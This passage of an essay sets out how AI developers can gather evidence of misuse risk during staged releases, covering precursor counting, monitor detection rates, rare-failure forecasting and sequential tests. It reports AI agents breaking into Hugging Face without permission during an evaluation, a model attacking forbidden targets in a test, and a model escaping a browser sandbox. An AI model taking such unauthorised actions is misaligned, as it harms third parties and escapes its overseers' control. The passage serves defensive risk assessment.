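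### Why a run of quiet precedents proves little

If developers stop a staged release whenever they detect severe misuse, every release that runs to completion will have had quiet intervals, however dangerous the models are. This selection effect weakens an argument that a developer might make from the whole history, which is that companies have released many models in stages, every stage was quiet, and the releases went ahead without disaster. The quietness of the stages supports that argument much less than it seems to.

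Suppose 100 developers each run a six-month stage like the one in the running example, where a dangerous model has about a 12% chance of producing an alarm. Any developer that gets an alarm cancels the release, and the rest publish.

| Dangerous models out of 100 | Releases stopped by an alarm | Completed releases | Share of completed releases with a quiet interval | Share of completed releases that are dangerous |
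|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 100% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 100% | 47% |

Completed releases have the same perfect record in all three rows. The likelihood ratio of that record is 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's belief about how many models are dangerous. The informative number is in the second column, but to calculate a rate from it we would need to know about every stage that began.

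How an observer picks the stages can make a large difference. If the observer picks ten stages before they start and all ten models are dangerous, the probability that every stage is quiet is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%. Ten quiet stages would therefore be some evidence against all ten models being dangerous. They would be no evidence if the observer had picked them because the releases went ahead.

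Developers don't stop for every warning. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 days after unflattering test results. Those warnings came from tests, and severe misuse would presumably have been much harder to ignore. The more readily developers stop for warnings, the less we can learn from a quiet interval before a completed release.

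Interruptions do happen. In 2026 the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That interruption was visible because the order was public and the models were already in use. A company that quietly drops a plan to publish weights has little reason to disclose the plan, and if it doesn't, the case is missing from the list of precedents.

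Despite the selection effect, if a model's weights have been public for years without a disaster, that is evidence about those weights. But there are only five open releases to learn from, namely GPT-2, Stable Diffusion, gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if none of them ever leads to severe misuse, and we treat the next model as a random draw from the same group, the 95% upper limit on its chance of leading to severe misuse is 45%. The next model will probably also be more capable than all five.

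## Which measurements would tell a developer more than waiting?

A developer can learn faster by watching for events more common than severe misuse, or by running experiments that don't depend on attackers. Each method requires less waiting but relies on an assumption, and its evidence is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Counting attempts

A precursor is a more frequent, less harmful event that tends to come before severe misuse, such as a blocked attempt. Suppose that in the running example 50 attempts precede each severe event, and the developer detects a tenth of them. A dangerous model leads to an average of 0.25 severe events in six months, so:

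expected number of detected attempts = 0.25 × 50 × 0.1 = 1.25

power = 1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 71%

Watching only for severe events gave a power of 12%. The developer catches a smaller share of attempts than of severe events, but there are 50 times as many attempts. Detecting attempts also alerts the developer before a severe event happens, while there is still time to prevent harm.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of attempts to severe events. With five attempts per severe event, the power falls back to 12%, and with 500 it is almost 100%. To measure the ratio, the developer would need a record of severe events and the attempts that came before them, and no such record exists for AI.

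The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if one group makes many of them.

| Who makes the 50 attempts | Power over six months |
|---|---|
| 50 groups, one attempt each | 71% |
| 5 groups, ten attempts each | 56% |
| One group | 22% |
| One group, and the monitors catch either all of its attempts (10% chance) or none | 2.5% |

If a single group makes all 50 attempts, the developer almost certainly notices it, but most six-month stages have no such group. If the group is also good at hiding, counting attempts is worse than waiting for severe events.

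People try to misuse safe models too, because they don't know in advance what a model can do. Suppose a safe model attracts half as many attempts as a dangerous one. Detecting no attempts then has a likelihood ratio of e^(−1.25)/e^(−0.625), or 0.54, and lowers a 10% probability of danger to 5.6%. If a safe model attracted no attempts, the probability would fall to 3.1%. The developer could count only attempts in which the model gave real help, which a weak model can't give, but there would be fewer of those to detect.

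### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether minor incidents are precursors of major ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich concluded from about 50,000 workplace incidents that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle. Many safety managers took it to mean that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so preventing minor ones would also prevent major ones.

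Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts the experience of Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. They struggled to convince senior managers, who believed that reducing minor injuries towards zero would also eliminate deaths. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in spam as reassurance about biological attacks.

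Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012 by checking whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. After they allowed for hours worked and other kinds of incident, each permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, and each reported near miss raised them by 2%. Injuries between these two in severity, including those that kept workers off work for some days, had no clear effect.

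Near misses predicted deaths better than many actual injuries did. Yorio and Moore suggest this may be because about three quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a mine's roof or face, which could easily have killed anyone standing underneath. The study didn't examine causes directly, and the researchers found no fixed ratio between small incidents and deaths. They expect fewer small incidents to mean fewer deaths, but they don't know how many fewer.

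A developer would learn more by counting events that differ from severe misuse mainly by luck. A group getting a working attack plan from the model and then failing for lack of money is a much better precursor than a thousand people asking crude questions and being refused.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

American nuclear regulators score each event separately, so they don't need a fixed ratio. For a reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, analysts take the event as given and use a model of that plant to calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. For broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if the relevant figure is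 at least one in a million.

Scoring matters because precursors differ widely in risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Counting precursors without scoring them would give each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

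A developer could score misuse attempts in the same way. If each of 10,000 blocked questions had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a severe attack, the expected number of severe attacks from all of them would be 0.01. For one group that got past the safeguards and had a 5% chance of success, the expected number would be 0.05, five times as many.

Those probabilities are hard to find. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the nuclear programme relies on mandatory reporting of unusual events, permanent inspectors at every plant, and potentially severe penalties for hiding something. Analysts also started with risk models of reactors, which they have refined over decades. With such models, they could estimate from 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 that severe core damage would occur about once in every 430 years of running a reactor.

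AI developers have no comparable reporting system and no tested model of how misuse leads to catastrophe. The nuclear programme also leaves out security-related events, so it offers little guidance on deliberate attacks. Unlike a faulty generator, an attacker who learns which events a developer counts can try to avoid them.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer can also learn more from each test request. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will give a harmful answer to it. That probability can be far too small to show up in a single try.

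The riskiest of 1,000 requests will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest of 100. The researchers found that the increase follows a regular pattern. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n requests, then roughly:

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−a)

The constants C and a come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has gone from −6 to −5, so it has shrunk in size by a sixth. If it shrinks by another sixth with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about one in 15,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 3,000. The developer can make this forecast even if the model gave no harmful answers in the test.

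Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the requests underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model it should hold back.

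The forecast can be off by up to a factor of ten, which is a large error, but a developer doesn't have to wait months for it. Its main weakness is that it assumes test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. A developer that tests with clumsy requests will get a good forecast only of what clumsy attackers can do. The researchers also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue that far, but it may not.

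The paper suggests applying the method to real traffic during a release to forecast how much longer the release can continue at low risk. This would be a good use of a hosted stage because the requests would come from actual users, though it wouldn't cover attackers who are waiting for the weights.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from engineers who heat or shake electronics to make faults appear sooner. The method sends a model the same requests many times, including at settings that make its answers more random. Some models that had similar scores when asked only a few times failed at substantially different rates with repeated testing. Broadwater treats the repeated answers as independent and warns that the results may look too precise if they aren't.

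As with other tests of harmful answers, a developer would still have to estimate how many of those answers lead to attacks.

### Planting cases to measure detection

The detection probability d is easier to measure than the misuse rate, because a developer can create test cases itself. It can hire people to simulate misuse on the live service, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the team catches.

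If the team catches 20 out of 20, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower limit on d:

d^20 = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.86

If the team catches all 20 planted cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that d, the probability of detecting misuse like those cases, is at least 86%. If the team misses two, the lower limit drops to about 72%. To show that d is at least 99%, the team would have to catch 299 out of 299.

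Planted cases can therefore let a developer estimate d separately from λ, but they don't make severe misuse more frequent. In the running example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.86 increases the power of a six-month stage only from 12% to 19%.

The result also applies only to misuse that resembles the simulations. Testing twenty versions of one trick is closer to running one test than twenty. A hired tester who spends an afternoon on a fake attack won't behave like a state-backed group that spreads its work over months and several models. Simulations on the service test whether the developer would notice suspicious requests, but not whether police could trace a real attack back to the model.

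A developer can also run a past incident through its current monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the break-in (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Such tests are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a blind test because the people running them already know what to look for.

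### Testing what the model can do

Direct tests of a model's abilities can reveal a danger before anyone has had a chance to misuse the model. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of a model called Astra and expanded its safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach that level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

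Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark for writing attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, in software that web browsers use to run code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

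These tests took weeks and didn't require any real attacks to occur. They bear directly on severe misuse, because a model that can do this in a laboratory could do it for an attacker. OpenAI ran the browser-flaw tests with the model's settings for approved security work, which are less strict than the defaults. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary user of the hosted service could do, but are closer to what someone with the model's weights could do.

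For biological weapons, a developer also needs to know whether people can turn the model's advice into laboratory work. A controlled trial can measure this. The developer recruits people without training in biology and randomly assigns half of them to use the model and the other half to use only the internet. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones.

Such a trial also needs enough participants to detect a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. A trial with 100 people in each group has about a 95% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, but a trial with 20 in each has about a one-in-three chance. A small trial that finds no effect can therefore be as uninformative as a short interval with no detected misuse.

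A trial result can help estimate the misuse rate. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success without the model. That is an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the model triples each group's chance, the rate rises to 0.6. The trial can estimate the factor of three if success at the harmless tasks is a good guide to success at a real attack, but the developer must get the number of groups and their chance of success without the model from other sources.

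Trials of novices leave out teams with months to work and experts, who may gain more or less from the model than novices do. Both kinds of test also miss tools that people build after the release, as ARTEX showed for hacking. Developers can test only for harms they have thought of.

### Checking every week without false alarms

A developer that monitors a stage will want to check the data before the stage ends, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If it tests each week's data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks.

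Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) describes one kind as a betting game. A player starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing is wrong, the player has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. So the developer can check the balance as often as it likes and raise an alarm at $20.

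Suppose the developer normally detects one serious misuse attempt a week and would be worried by three. In a week with x attempts, a suitable bet multiplies the player's money by 3^x × e^(−2). If three successive weeks had three, two and four attempts, the $1 would grow to $3.70, then $4.50, then $49, so the alarm would come in the third week.

Vaccine regulators use sequential tests because some side effects are too rare to show up in trials. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied one to records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. They chose three possible side effects in advance and took their normal rates from 2018 and 2019. Each month they compared the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected from those rates, adjusting for records that hadn't arrived yet. They also tracked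 a bowel condition that vaccines shouldn't affect, because an apparent rise in it would suggest a problem with the data.

The test raised its first alarm for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in data up to 30 September 2021. People aged 18 to 39 had had 11 cases after a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, when about 1.6 were expected. Korean authorities recognised the link in March 2022. The test raised no alarm for heart attacks or for the bowel condition.

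The researchers did this afterwards, as if they had been monitoring at the time, and they warn that news from abroad may have made Korean doctors quicker to diagnose myocarditis. They corrected for checking each group of patients repeatedly, but not for testing many groups. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) found that some false alarms in an American vaccine monitoring system were preventable, but that others will occur in any such system. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone treats it as proof.

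An AI developer would also need a normal rate of precursors, which it could take from its previous model and adjust for the number of users. It would have to keep its detection methods constant, or measure how they changed, and allow for cases discovered late. Spam could serve as a control, like the bowel condition, if the new model is no better at writing it. If detected spam and hacking attempts rise together, the cause is probably more users or better monitoring.

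But sequential monitoring can't make up for a lack of events. To justify a release, the developer would have to bet against the claim that its model is dangerous. In the running example, six months with no detections would turn $1 into only $1.13. Reaching $20 would take 12 years without a detection, the same as under the rule of three.

### What waiting can still reveal

One argument for waiting is that all these methods are designed to detect something specific, while real users do things nobody planned for. Myocarditis supports this argument. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* reports that the first sign of it came from individual case reports in Israel and the United States, and that planned analyses later supported it. The Hugging Face break-in is a similar case in AI, though it involved agents acting without permission rather than human misuse. OpenAI later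 used the incident to design a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

A stage with many different users is worth having because it can reveal misuse that the developer did not foresee. But the misuse has to occur during the stage, and someone has to notice it. Suppose the developer detects half of all cases. If an unforeseen kind of misuse occurs ten times a year, a six-month stage has a 92% chance of revealing it. If it occurs once every two years, the chance is 12%, the same as for expected misuse that is equally rare and equally hard to detect. An absence of surprises therefore does little to rule out rare kinds of misuse.

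### A protocol to write before the stage

A developer can combine these measurements, but it should decide beforehand what each result would mean. When OpenAI gave a small group early access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities, it said it would expand access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". That standard lets the company decide afterwards what counts as right.

The protocol should begin by identifying the harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise developers' safety arguments that rest on finding no problems at deployment. They point out that aviation engineers consider a design safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development to reduce danger, not just because test planes didn't crash. Engineers identify the hazards first and then look for evidence about each one.

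A protocol for the running example might contain the following. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Item | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Harm | A cyberattack that cuts off power or water to at least 100,000 people for a day |
| Rate that matters | One such attack every two years during the hosted stage |
| Probability of danger | 10% now; publish the weights only below 1% |
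| Ability test | Experts attack a simulated utility using the model without safeguards. They succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones |
| Precursor | A separate group tries to use the model against a utility. A dangerous model attracts 25 groups a year, a safe one 12.5 |
| Detection | The monitors catch a tenth of the groups |
| Check on detection | The monitors must catch at least 5 of 20 planted cases |
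| Expected power | 71% over six months, from precursors alone |
| Result that stops the release | The experts succeed, or the monitors detect a single group or a severe attack |
| Result that permits it | The experts fail, the check succeeds, and the monitors detect no group in six months |

The developer should run the ability test first, because if the experts succeed, it needn't wait for the rest. If they fail, the probability of danger falls from 10% to 1.2%, which is still too high to publish the weights. If the monitors then detect no group in six months, the probability falls to 0.66% and the developer can publish. If they detect one group, it rises to 1.3% and the developer should withhold the weights.

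Catching only 5 of 20 planted cases is enough to show with 95% confidence that the monitors catch at least a tenth of such cases. The developer doesn't need to correct for checking every week, because the error rates below already cover the whole six months.

Under these rules, a dangerous model has a 3% chance of getting through and a safe model has a 48% chance. The developer would wrongly hold back about half of its safe models, mostly because people try to misuse those too. If the developer could find a precursor that is ten times rarer with safe models than with dangerous ones, 79% of safe models would get through.

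The decision to publish depends heavily on how many groups the developer assumes a dangerous model would attract for every severe attack. If it attracted only five instead of 50, and a safe model attracted half as many as the dangerous one, the same clean result would leave the probability of danger at about 1.1%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the developer should not publish. The calculation also assumes that the ability test and the monitors don't miss the same kinds of danger. Because the monitors can't detect people who are waiting for the weights, the threshold has to account for the harm those people might do.

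If users or outside researchers report a serious kind of misuse during the wait, and the protocol doesn't cover it, the developer should also pause the release and write a new protocol that does. A lack of such reports shouldn't count towards permission to publish.
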